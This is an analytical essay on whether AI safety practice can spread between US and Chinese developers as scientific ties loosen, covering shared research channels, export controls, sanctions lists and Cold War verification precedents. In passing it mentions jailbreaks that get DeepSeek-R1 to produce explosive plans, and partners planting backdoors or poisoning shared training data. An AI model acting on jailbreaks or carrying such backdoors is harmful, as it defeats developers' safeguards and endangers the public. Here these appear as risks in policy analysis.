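# US–China scientific decoupling and the spread of AI safety practice

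## What US and Chinese AI researchers share, and why safety practice might travel with it

Scientific decoupling is the loosening, deliberate or gradual, of scientific and technical ties between countries, here the United States and China. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the two countries have a large shared research base. They read the same papers, submit work to the same conferences, run much of the same software and have trained models on chips from the same American company, and many have studied or worked in both countries. Both governments have restricted parts of this base since 2018, when the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions aimed at economic espionage.

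Researchers publish methods for making AI models safer in the same places as their other AI work, so a Chinese lab can read about an American lab's new safety test the day it appears, and vice versa. Some people conclude that developers in the two countries will come to handle danger in similar ways, even without a treaty. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the two sides have in common.

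### The parts of the shared base

AI researchers post most of their work as preprints, which anyone can read before a journal or conference has reviewed them. They also write papers together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China passed the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, and it still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author at all, though, so in this field the two sides mostly share by reading each other. (In AI as a whole, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) date the peak of collaboration to 2017–2021.)

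Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because acceptance at a major one counts much as journal publication does elsewhere. Researchers from many countries review the submissions. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) draws tens of thousands of people. According to a count cited by The Wire China, China overtook the US in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the top contributor.

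Researchers in both countries also share open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tracked who adopts which models. Chinese developers widely used American open models, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the models of the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek spread quickly among American developers. Just after a release, adoption rates were similar in both countries, although adoption levelled off sooner in the US. Researchers publishing scientific papers in the two countries used Chinese open models at broadly comparable rates. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* even calls these models "unavoidable" in global competition. Researchers also share free software for working with the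 models, such as vLLM, a program that runs them and can get two to four times as much work out of the same machine.

Developers in both countries have relied on chips from the American company Nvidia, but they have not had the same products to choose from since the US introduced export controls on advanced chips to China. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules at the time.

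Of the things US and Chinese AI researchers share, people are the hardest to count, but work from 2015 gives a fair idea of what they add. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in 1998, and by the 2010s its Beijing lab employed Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, who wanted to make neural networks deeper. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and more layers should let it compute more, but in practice performance got worse beyond a certain depth. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) changed what a block of layers learns. If the ideal output of a block for an input x is H(x), the block learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the network then adds x back to give F(x) + x. A block with nothing useful to contribute can learn F(x) = 0 and pass its input along unchanged. With this change the team trained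 networks of up to 152 layers, eight times the depth of VGG, an earlier standard design.

Bela reports in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* that the journal *Nature* found the paper to be the most cited of the century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. Residual connections are now in virtually every generative AI model, according to Kaiming He's own web page. He left Beijing for Facebook's AI lab in 2016, moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024 and works part-time for Google DeepMind.

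The paper is an unusual example of joint work. All four authors had taken their degrees in mainland China or Hong Kong and worked in Beijing, so a count of papers with one author in each country could miss it. Its American links were the employer, the conference and, later, the first author's career. It was also about image recognition, and researchers everywhere had a reason to copy its residual connections because they made networks work better, but they may have no such reason to copy a safety method.

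### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its models. For example, a tester might repeatedly ask a model how to make an explosive, in different wordings and with "jailbreaks" designed to trick it past its training, and count how often it gives a usable answer. DeepSeek ran tests of this general sort on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with a separate risk-control system. They also conceded that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make those plans more workable.

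Safety training changes the model itself. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. R1's training included a late stage of reinforcement learning meant to make it more helpful and harmless.

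A published risk threshold is a developer's promise that if a model can give real help to, say, someone building a biological weapon, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Making this promise requires no technique. Such promises were the core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counts sixteen signatories, one of which, Zhipu, was a Chinese developer.

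### The convergence argument

The convergence argument is that developers who share a research base will come to share safety practice. Its premises follow, each with the restrictions that work against it.

1. Developers in both countries build their models by the same methods. Export controls on chips work against this, since a lab that is short of computing power has a reason to look for methods of its own.
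2. They learn those methods from the same literature. Sanctions that keep an organisation's papers out of a conference or journal work against this, and so do funding rules that discourage joint authorship.
3. Safety methods are part of that literature. Secrecy is the threat here, whether a company keeps its safety work to itself or a government decides that a subject, such as testing what a model knows about nerve agents, is too sensitive to publish.
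4. The same reviewers and peers judge the work. Visa refusals, Chinese limits on researchers' travel and prosecutions that frighten people away from collaborating all work against this.
5. Therefore safety practice in the two countries will grow alike.

The first four premises still held up fairly well as late as 2025, and the R1 paper is good evidence for that. Guo and colleagues scored their model on the standard English-language benchmarks as well as Chinese ones, compared its safety with an American model's, and published in *Nature*, a British journal. One of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. The review also put some of the company's answers on the record. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in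 Landmark Paper* reports that documents released with the paper include a statement that R1's success did not depend on training on the output of rival models.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that a lab would know about a safety practice, not that it would want to adopt it. This gap hardly matters for some methods. RLHF, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful, which Bucknall and colleagues call a capability externality. A lab that copies it to get a better chatbot also acquires a main tool of safety training. By contrast, a developer that publishes a threshold gains nothing in performance and gives up some freedom. Training methods should therefore spread easily between the two countries and thresholds with difficulty, with tests somewhere in between.

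The limited evidence fits that expectation fairly well. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments. Its wording is very close to the Seoul text, and in places identical, so Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about the models' limitations, but the commitments left out Seoul's emphasis on red lines. Singer suggests this was because Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and did not want to appear to be overregulating. That explanation has nothing to do with access to papers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports a similar split. Shanghai AI Laboratory was using some of the same evaluation methods as American and British evaluators, while Chinese labs in general knew of the Western tests for dangerous capabilities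 but had not yet adopted them systematically.

Rivals do seem to have a motive to share safety knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of an international meeting of scientists, argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still exchange safety information. But aircraft makers also answer to regulators who can ground a plane, and no regulator has that power over both American and Chinese AI developers.

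### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working together and that nobody writes down. Guo and colleagues published R1's reward design and many of its training settings, which any competent lab can read. It is harder to learn from a paper how a team decides which borderline answers count as harmful, which batches of training data to throw away, or when a model has become so cautious that it refuses harmless questions. Someone who has sat through a year of those decisions can take that knowledge to their next job. Downloading the model helps a little, because outsiders can test what it refuses, but those tests don't show why its developers drew the line there.

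Passing on this sort of knowledge was part of Microsoft Research Asia's work. Two of the four residual-network authors, Ren and Zhang, took doctorates that their universities ran jointly with the lab, according to the Future Science Prize's *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate* page. They learned to do research alongside experienced researchers.

Restrictions affect tacit knowledge much more than written knowledge. A researcher who is refused a visa can still read preprints but misses the informal conversations after a talk. If safety practice is mostly written, the argument for convergence would hold even if US and Chinese researchers met far less often. If it is mostly tacit, access to preprints would do little to make up for the lost contact. The balance most likely varies by practice. A benchmark spreads easily because it is a file of questions with a scoring rule,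 while the judgement needed to run a safety team is probably hard to pass on without direct contact.

### Which list an organisation is on

American restrictions often take the form of lists. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to an organisation on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps, and BIS will most often presume to refuse one. Other dealings remain legal, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), although BIS urges caution, and releasing controlled technology or source code to a listed organisation's employee inside the US may also require an export licence. The list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is much harsher. The US blocks their assets, and Americans generally may not deal with them, according to the *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* page of OFAC, the Treasury office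 in charge. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* rule treats peer review and publishing as services that the conference may not provide to anyone on the SDN list, but it allows papers from organisations that are only under other US restrictions. The Pentagon has two more lists, which Sanctions Checklist compares in *US Department of Defense sanctions-related lists*. One, under Section 1286, names foreign institutions and talent programmes of concern, and matters mostly to universities that want Pentagon research money. The other, under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, names Chinese military companies that operate in the US, and the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) added Alibaba and Baidu. A company on the 1260H list mainly loses federal business, and in biotechnology it also loses grants and research funding, according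 to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Alibaba's researchers can still submit papers to NeurIPS despite the listing.

### Two rates without a common unit

It is not possible to say whether the shared base is shrinking faster than safety practice can spread, because the two rates have no common unit. The base shrinks in percentage points of joint papers, in refused visas, and in chips that Nvidia cannot sell. Practice spreads in numbers of developers who run a certain test or publish a threshold. If joint papers fell by a tenth in a year when three more Chinese developers published thresholds, there would be no way to tell which change was larger. Even the different parts of the base are hard to add together, since one experienced engineer who changes employer may pass on more than a thousand citations do.

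For each channel, one can observe separately whether it has narrowed and whether new safety practice still arrives through it. A conference might lose half its Chinese attendees while Chinese labs keep adopting the tests presented there from the posted papers. Or a channel might stay open, as the trade in open-weight models largely has, and carry a great deal of capability but very little safety practice.

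Jin and colleagues' results suggest that averaging across channels of exchange can mislead. American researchers wrote freely about Qwen and DeepSeek in papers, but US patents almost never mentioned either. The team suspects that company lawyers account for much of the difference, and that American firms use Chinese models more than their patents indicate. Where a channel shows little exchange, people may simply have stopped acknowledging it.

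For the second observation, a useful record would give the date a safety method appears in one country, the date a developer in the other first uses it, and the route it took, if a citation, borrowed code or a new hire shows it. The method has to be recent. A Chinese developer that uses RLHF today may well have learned it from papers published before the chip controls of October 2022, so its use of RLHF now is not evidence that the same route is still open.

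## The case that separation will slow the spread of safety practice

Most people who want to keep US–China research ties are defending science as a whole, and AI safety is a small part of their concern. The most detailed defence is *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, by Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner (2025) for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. They argue mainly from American interests. China now produces nearly 30% of the world's scientific papers, almost twice the American share, so Americans who drop their Chinese contacts lose touch with much of the leading research. Simon and Wagner propose "smart openness", in which US agencies would sort research fields into green, amber and red lists. AI ethics might be green. Reinforcement learning for autonomous machines would be amber and need precautions such as a technical review before publication, while AI for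 targeting would be red. The report mentions AI safety only briefly, among the questions that Simon and Wagner expect communities of researchers to settle long before governments write rules.

Other scientists make a more general case for collaboration. In Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, Tang Li of Fudan University says that scientific partnerships could help bridge the gap between the two countries, and Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney worries that the two countries will duplicate each other's research. UC San Diego's *Being Tough on China Is Bad for Science* reports that three senior Chinese and three senior American scientists called for renewed collaboration in a *Nature* commentary, and lists clean energy and better drugs among the benefits at stake.

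Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate on only some parts of AI safety at acceptable risk, including shared protocols and ways of verifying what another party is doing with AI. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) argues from his experience directing Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and later working with weapons scientists in both Russia and China.

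Between them, these people argue that joint work passes on methods and standards of evidence, lets each side see what the other can do, and builds the trust that later agreements need. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. A joint paper might pass on a method without building trust, and a visit to a rival's lab might show what the rival can do without changing how anyone works.

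### Methods and standards of evidence

Two teams that write a paper together have to agree on what would count as a result. In safety testing, they might have to decide how many jailbreaks to try, who judges whether an answer is dangerous, and whether to report the tests that the model failed. A researcher who has settled those questions with a partner abroad may keep settling them the same way. Simon and Wagner argue more generally that, for decades, Chinese scientists who trained in the US took home a respect for openness and peer review along with their technical skills.

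Nuclear security is a closer parallel, because it involved the spread of a safety practice between the same two countries. Hecker (2011), in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, recalls that the Chinese nuclear laboratories he visited in 1994 protected their materials in the Soviet style, mainly by physical means. American and Chinese specialists then worked together on control and accounting, the practice of tracking how much plutonium or enriched uranium a site holds so that a theft would show up in the records. They gave a joint demonstration at a civilian site in Beijing in 1998. The next year, a congressional report accused China of penetrating the American weapons laboratories. All scientific cooperation between the nuclear laboratories stopped, and meaningful contact didn't resume until 2004. Hecker nonetheless credits collaboration with the US for China's modern system of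 nuclear regulation, and says that China has improved how it secures its nuclear materials.

He took part in the work, and we can't observe how China would have done without American help. By his account China was also a latecomer and eager to learn, while researchers at a leading Chinese AI lab today may not see themselves as pupils. The nuclear specialists also set out to share this particular practice, with Washington's approval, whereas the convergence argument expects AI safety practice to spread as a by-product of joint papers.

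The Quincy paper also contains a tension. Simon and Wagner point out that Chinese science kept improving while joint work with Americans fell, and infer that much of it never depended on the US. If that is true of technical skill, it may also be true of safety practice. They could answer that norms need personal contact more than techniques do, since researchers can test a technique on a benchmark but can't test a norm that way. That seems plausible, but the number of joint papers can't show whether it is true.

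### Are joint papers better papers?

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues tried to measure the value of joint work in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), using data on 362,929 AI scientists and about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in its first two years. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the lab, and counted it as joint if at least one co-author worked in the other country.

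Joint papers tend to have more authors, and Chinese-led papers with American co-authors come more often from top institutions. The team therefore compared each joint paper with others from the same year that had the same number of authors and the same last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors drew more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors showed no citation gain in the first decade, but a significant one in the last five years.

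Selection could produce this result even if collaboration improved nothing. Suppose a professor in Pittsburgh has ten projects a year and takes the most promising one to the best person she knows in Beijing. That paper would probably have done well with an all-American team, yet in the data it counts as a success for collaboration. Matching on her university doesn't help, because it doesn't account for how good the project or the co-authors were. AlShebli and colleagues also compared papers with the same last author, and the advantage held up, so better professors collaborating more can't be the whole explanation. But the professor in Pittsburgh would still show an advantage in that comparison, because she takes her best project to Beijing.

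A joint paper may also be cited more because it reaches more readers. To check this, the team excluded American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones. This still counts citations of an American-led paper by its Chinese co-author's colleagues. However, a larger share of joint papers than of other papers appeared at the five top AI conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. A wider audience therefore can't be the whole explanation, although selection still could be.

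Better evidence would come from ties that broke for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Scientific American describes one such study in the life sciences. While the US National Institutes of Health was investigating researchers over foreign interference, American scientists with collaborators in China were less productive than colleagues with partners elsewhere. This suggests that losing the collaborations hurt their work, although fear of an investigation could have distracted them even if the collaborations weren't useful.

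Even a proven gain in citations would be weak evidence about safety, since a trick for training models faster might be cited thousands of times. AlShebli and colleagues' findings on scientists who moved between the two countries are more useful here, because people carry the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. AI scientists in China who had moved there from the US had US-based co-authors on 54% of their later papers, against under 3% for comparable scientists who hadn't made the move. In the other direction, the figures were 42% and 1.5%. Joint work seems to depend heavily on people who have worked in both countries.

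### Seeing what the other side can do

Simon and Wagner claim that working contacts give Americans an unclassified, firsthand view of Chinese abilities that is often better than what intelligence agencies collect. They expect Americans to lose more from separation, because Chinese scientists will go on reading American papers while more Chinese work now appears in domestic journals, most of it in Chinese.

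Hecker describes how contact between two young physicists eventually led to an American visit to China's nuclear test site. In 1964 Yang Fujia and Ray Nix were in the same research group in Copenhagen. Yang went home to Fudan University and Nix joined Los Alamos. They stayed in touch, and Yang visited Los Alamos with a delegation in 1978. Through his contacts there, he invited Harold Agnew, then its director, to China. Agnew agreed to a second trip on condition that he could see the test site, Lop Nur, where no Westerner had been. He walked through the tunnels, picked up some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. The Americans wanted to know about the ground because it affects the seismic signal from a test.

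In AI, visibility could affect safety practice because a company that believes its rivals skip safety tests has an excuse to skip its own. It would lose that excuse if it saw them running the tests, but would have a stronger one if it saw them skipping tests. It is also unclear how much academic co-authors would see. A collaborator at a Chinese university may not know which tests a company ran before release or what it did about the failures, and probing a downloaded model doesn't reveal this either.

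### Trust, and two Cold War precedents

Simon says in China Daily, a state newspaper, that scientific exchange can create channels of communication and reduce misperceptions even between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues cite the two Cold War episodes usually used to support this claim.

In the early 1960s the US told the Soviet Union about Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared at most a basic design. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Sharing the idea took no joint research. Scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories had little contact at the time because, as Hecker puts it, they were in a technological race. Rivals who share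 very little can therefore apparently still pass on a safety idea that is easy to explain and useful to both sides, although this doesn't ensure that the recipient will adopt it.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much more elaborate. A 1974 treaty had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without specifying how to check. Participants in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) say about 160 claims of cheating were on file in Geneva. Each country had been estimating the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers run a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave along it. To use it, each side would have to let the other's scientists onto its test site.

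After their summit at Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev asked their scientists to work out how to verify limits on nuclear tests. In 1988, teams from both countries measured an American test in Nevada and then a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Those measurements cleared the way for ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990.

In this case the joint work came before most of the trust. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment gave scientists from the two sides' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact mattered more than the monitoring techniques. Troy Wade, who took part in the American negotiations, recalls in UNLV's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents,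 but he also thought the relationships were important after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994 American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure Russia's nuclear materials, and Hecker says hundreds of American specialists took part over the next 17 years. This is good evidence that trust from one joint project can help start another.

The experiment had a common research base, though a limited one. John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist, told Los Alamos Science that Soviet weapons scientists had published important papers on shock waves since the late 1950s, and that the two sides cited each other and had a good idea of the quality of each other's work. When they finally met in the 1980s, he said, it was "like meeting old colleagues". One of these Soviet physicists, Rurik Trunin, was on the team that went to Nevada.

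Scientists could learn only so much from reading published work. Los Alamos copied a Soviet generator of intense magnetic fields to see whether it worked as well as its inventor had reported. Max Fowler, a Los Alamos physicist in the same field, recalled that the copy did better than the published description in one respect and worse in another, and he was interested in the part that worked worse.

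The Soviet and American scientists who measured those explosions had previously shared mostly papers. For years the Soviet government had kept some of its weapons scientists away from international conferences. If every joint US–China AI project ended tomorrow, researchers in the two countries would still have more in common than the Soviets and Americans had in 1986. The precedent supports the claim that joint work builds trust, but it doesn't show that governments need a broad research base before they can begin it.

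### What should happen if the base shrinks

If the advocates of research ties are right, the damage will be uneven. Chinese labs will keep picking up new benchmarks from preprints, but they will be slower to adopt practices that depend on judgement, such as deciding when a worrying test result should delay a release. American researchers will lose track of Chinese safety work sooner than Chinese researchers lose track of theirs. Officials who want an agreement on AI will still be able to bring experts together, but the experts will first need time to find out whether they can rely on each other.

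The damage should also appear late. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who moved from the US to China collaborated with Americans at a rate of 57% just after the move and about 36% a decade later. Scientists who moved in 2017 could therefore keep a Chinese lab well connected in 2027, even if nobody had followed them. The lab's safety practice might start to drift only as those contacts lapsed. If Chinese developers with few American contacts adopted new safety methods as quickly as those with many, that would count against this view.

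## The case for separating research on security grounds

People who want to cut research ties worry that a Chinese scientist who works alongside an American one learns things that no paper contains. Their opponents mostly agree that know-how spreads this way. If both sides are right, separation will slow the spread of safety practice as well as other expertise, and the dispute is over whether the added security is worth that loss.

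### The House committee's case

The most detailed American version of this case comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, counts about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. Just over half involved China's "defense research and industrial base", which the committee defines broadly. The definition includes the People's Liberation Army (PLA), state arms companies and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA. It also includes every university that China's defence-technology agency helps to run, among them Shanghai Jiao Tong, one of the country's leading universities.

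John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, argued at a hearing in July 2026 that China's policy of military-civil fusion removes the distinction between civilian and military research, so a partner's civilian status offers no protection (*Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, 2026). He concluded that American taxpayers should not pay for work with institutions that serve the Chinese military. He said the committee's investigation of the Department of Energy had found roughly 4,350 publications involving Chinese entities, more than half of them connected to defence institutions.

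The committee bases its claim that know-how is being transferred to China partly on Chinese government documents. One directive from five ministries encourages Chinese scholars abroad to take part-time posts in China, use foreign laboratories' equipment and funding for Chinese technology, and file Chinese patents on discoveries made at foreign institutions. The committee also complains that exchange is one-sided, because China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers.

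These documents are good evidence of what Beijing wanted. The paper counts are weaker evidence that it succeeded, because researchers can write a joint paper without transferring anything of military use. The committee's figures also vary. At the hearing, Moolenaar said *Fox in the Henhouse* had found about 2,400 papers, a thousand more than the report gives.

The committee's account of a case at Duke University comes closer to showing a transfer. In 2006 a Duke laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student, encouraged the group to work with a laboratory in China, and the faculty agreed. The committee says that Liu "allegedly" passed proprietary research to China, and that a Chinese production line for related materials "likely" supplies stealth fighters. If the account is right, the damage came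 through personal contact that Duke had approved.

### What the universities replied

Georgia Tech ran a joint institute in Shenzhen with Tianjin University. In May 2024 the House Select Committee on China (2024), joined by senior members of two other committees, demanded that Georgia Tech explain its partnership with a university that the committee tied to the PLA. The committee later named the institute in a report on joint research. ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* reports Georgia Tech's reply that the institute taught students, did no research, did not help transfer technology and sent no federal money to China. Georgia Tech had nevertheless already announced that it would leave the partnership, which it called "no longer tenable" because, four years earlier, the Commerce Department had accused Tianjin University of stealing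 trade secrets.

Georgia Tech and the committee were partly arguing about different things, because Georgia Tech was defending the institute's work and the committee was objecting to its partners. The committee regards joint institutes in general as transfer points because they operate under Chinese law and have majority-Chinese boards.

Other institutions have replied that the research was open. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* quotes Carnegie Science, a Washington research institution, which said the work the committee had criticised was fundamental, unclassified and public, and that the money came from the National Science Foundation, not the Pentagon. The committee answers that China exploits this openness. But the PLA can read a published paper whether or not an American helped to write it, so the committee's case for banning joint work depends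 on what partners learn beyond the paper, such as which approaches failed or how to run the equipment.

Moolenaar's first bill on the subject, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. In a letter asking Congress to drop the bill, the presidents of the Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities objected that its definitions would cover any agreement with any Chinese university in the previous five years. They said that existing project-by-project reviews were working and that cutting ties would keep Americans from seeing what China is doing in fields where it is ahead.

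The 2026 bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, is narrower. It would bar federal research money from collaborations with people and organisations on US government blacklists, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). Collaboration would include co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges. Agencies could grant waivers for critical national security, scientific or public health interests. Senator Jim Banks, the co-sponsor, said the Chinese Communist Party shouldn't get "a single dime" of American research funding.

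Funding bans have some Democratic support. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, co-sponsored two bills in May 2026 against universities that take research funding from China or run a branch campus there, and said that adversaries were exploiting universities to reach cutting-edge research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan group introduces bill axing grants to US universities* (2026). Democrats on the House Select Committee instead emphasise the danger from budget cuts and policies that scare talented researchers away from the United States, in *Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna’s Opening Statement* (2026).

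### Beijing's reasons

China has no real equivalent of a congressional hearing, so outsiders have to piece together its security case from laws, plans and the state press. This makes the case harder to test, but it doesn't make the fears behind it less serious.

Leaks are the most familiar worry. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets and also other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. An AI researcher could reasonably wonder whether the law covers an unpublished training method. A Chinese official could make the Duke argument in reverse, that a visiting engineer who explains how a Chinese lab trained a strong model on weak chips has given away something the published paper left out.

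Poaching is a related worry, since an engineer who moves takes years of such knowledge along. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, cites a study by the think tank MacroPolo. The study found that 38% of researchers at leading American AI institutions had been educated at Chinese universities, compared with 37% trained in the US. The newspaper uses the figure to argue that America needs Chinese talent, but an official in Beijing could equally see it as a measure of how much talent China has lost. The directives that so alarm the House committee make some sense as a response to that loss, because they encourage people who have left to contribute from abroad. China's State Secrets Law goes further for people in classified posts, who need permission to travel and face limits on their next job. Some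 AI researchers now need similar approval to travel, even though they work in a commercial field.

Beijing also has reason to fear foreign pressure on key people. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she couldn't go home for almost three years. American prosecutors accused her of fraud, but Beijing called the case political. By Beijing's reasoning, the founder of a leading AI company who flies to a conference could become a bargaining chip. The House committee says that Beijing itself uses pressure, inducements and Chinese law to make people of Chinese heritage serve the state. Each government therefore worries that the other will exploit researchers' personal ties, which makes even ordinary contact between colleagues look suspicious.

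China also wants technological self-reliance, but that aim is mainly about supply. Its five-year plan for 2021–2025 made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. American chip controls have since given Chinese companies a practical reason to want it too, because Washington can cut off a foreign supplier. But a country can make its own chips and still write papers with Americans. Self-reliance is therefore Beijing's weakest reason to restrict joint safety research, and fears about leaks and pressure on staff are much stronger ones.

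In public, Chinese officials and state media usually argue for cooperation. AP reports that the Chinese Embassy called *Fox in the Henhouse* "groundless". Science and Technology Daily calls comprehensive decoupling self-defeating and says China has always been open to cooperation on equal terms. Its article criticises the SIRA Act at length but does not discuss any of China's own restrictions.

### Can safety research be exempted?

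Keeping AI safety research open while restricting the rest would be difficult, because much safety research would meet the House committee's test for military relevance. One of the committee's examples is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang University, which is one of the Seven Sons. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of an agent that repeatedly chooses actions whose results are partly random. The committee points out that such models have uses in electronic warfare and autonomous systems, and that one of the Navy grants behind the paper was for planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems. That is a fair reason for concern about this grant. But Markov decision processes are also the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, which developers use to make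 chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

Bucknall and colleagues ask what a particular piece of joint safety work would give a rival. They name four risks:

1. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
3. It could expose sensitive information, for example about weapons or the weak points of a power grid.
4. It could give a partner an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

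They then apply these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Effect on capabilities | Sensitive information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking a claim about a model or a data centre | Usually small, if both sides already know what they are checking | Inspectors might learn about hardware or site security | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
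| Protocols: written procedures and shared definitions | Minimal, since they set down existing knowledge | Avoidable if the parties leave out sensitive subjects | Little direct access, though parties may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, since most tools have several uses | Depends on how much national infrastructure is involved | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
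| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Mostly indirect, but some testing techniques also improve performance | High for subjects such as cyberattacks | Joint testing may give partners access to models |

Verification seems well suited to cooperation because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement might similarly let an inspector confirm how much computing power a developer had used in training without seeing the model. A partner could still rig the checking software, so the researchers suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

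Evaluations are hard to share safely because they can also help developers make models more capable. To find out whether a model could help with an attack, testers have to draw out its best performance. Telling early language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and a similar technique discovered during a joint safety test would be just as useful to a developer who wanted a stronger model. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. This matters for the convergence argument because tests for severe dangers are among the practices that Chinese labs have been slow to adopt.

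The team ranked the areas only by risk and didn't try to measure what cooperation in each would achieve. An area can be safe for rivals to work on together because neither has much to learn from it. The team also says that its results are no reason to avoid joint work on infrastructure or evaluations.

### RLHF and a reporting form

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research, because it makes models both safer and more useful. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab together find a way to get the same effect from half as many human judgements. Each could use it to make its model refuse dangerous requests more often, but also to build a better coding assistant or, by changing what the judges reward, a model that carries out military orders more reliably. The lab that was behind might gain more. Either lab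 could also secretly add bad examples to the shared data. Labs in both countries already know standard RLHF, so a joint project using only that would give away little. The risk comes mostly from the improvement, which is also the reason to do the project.

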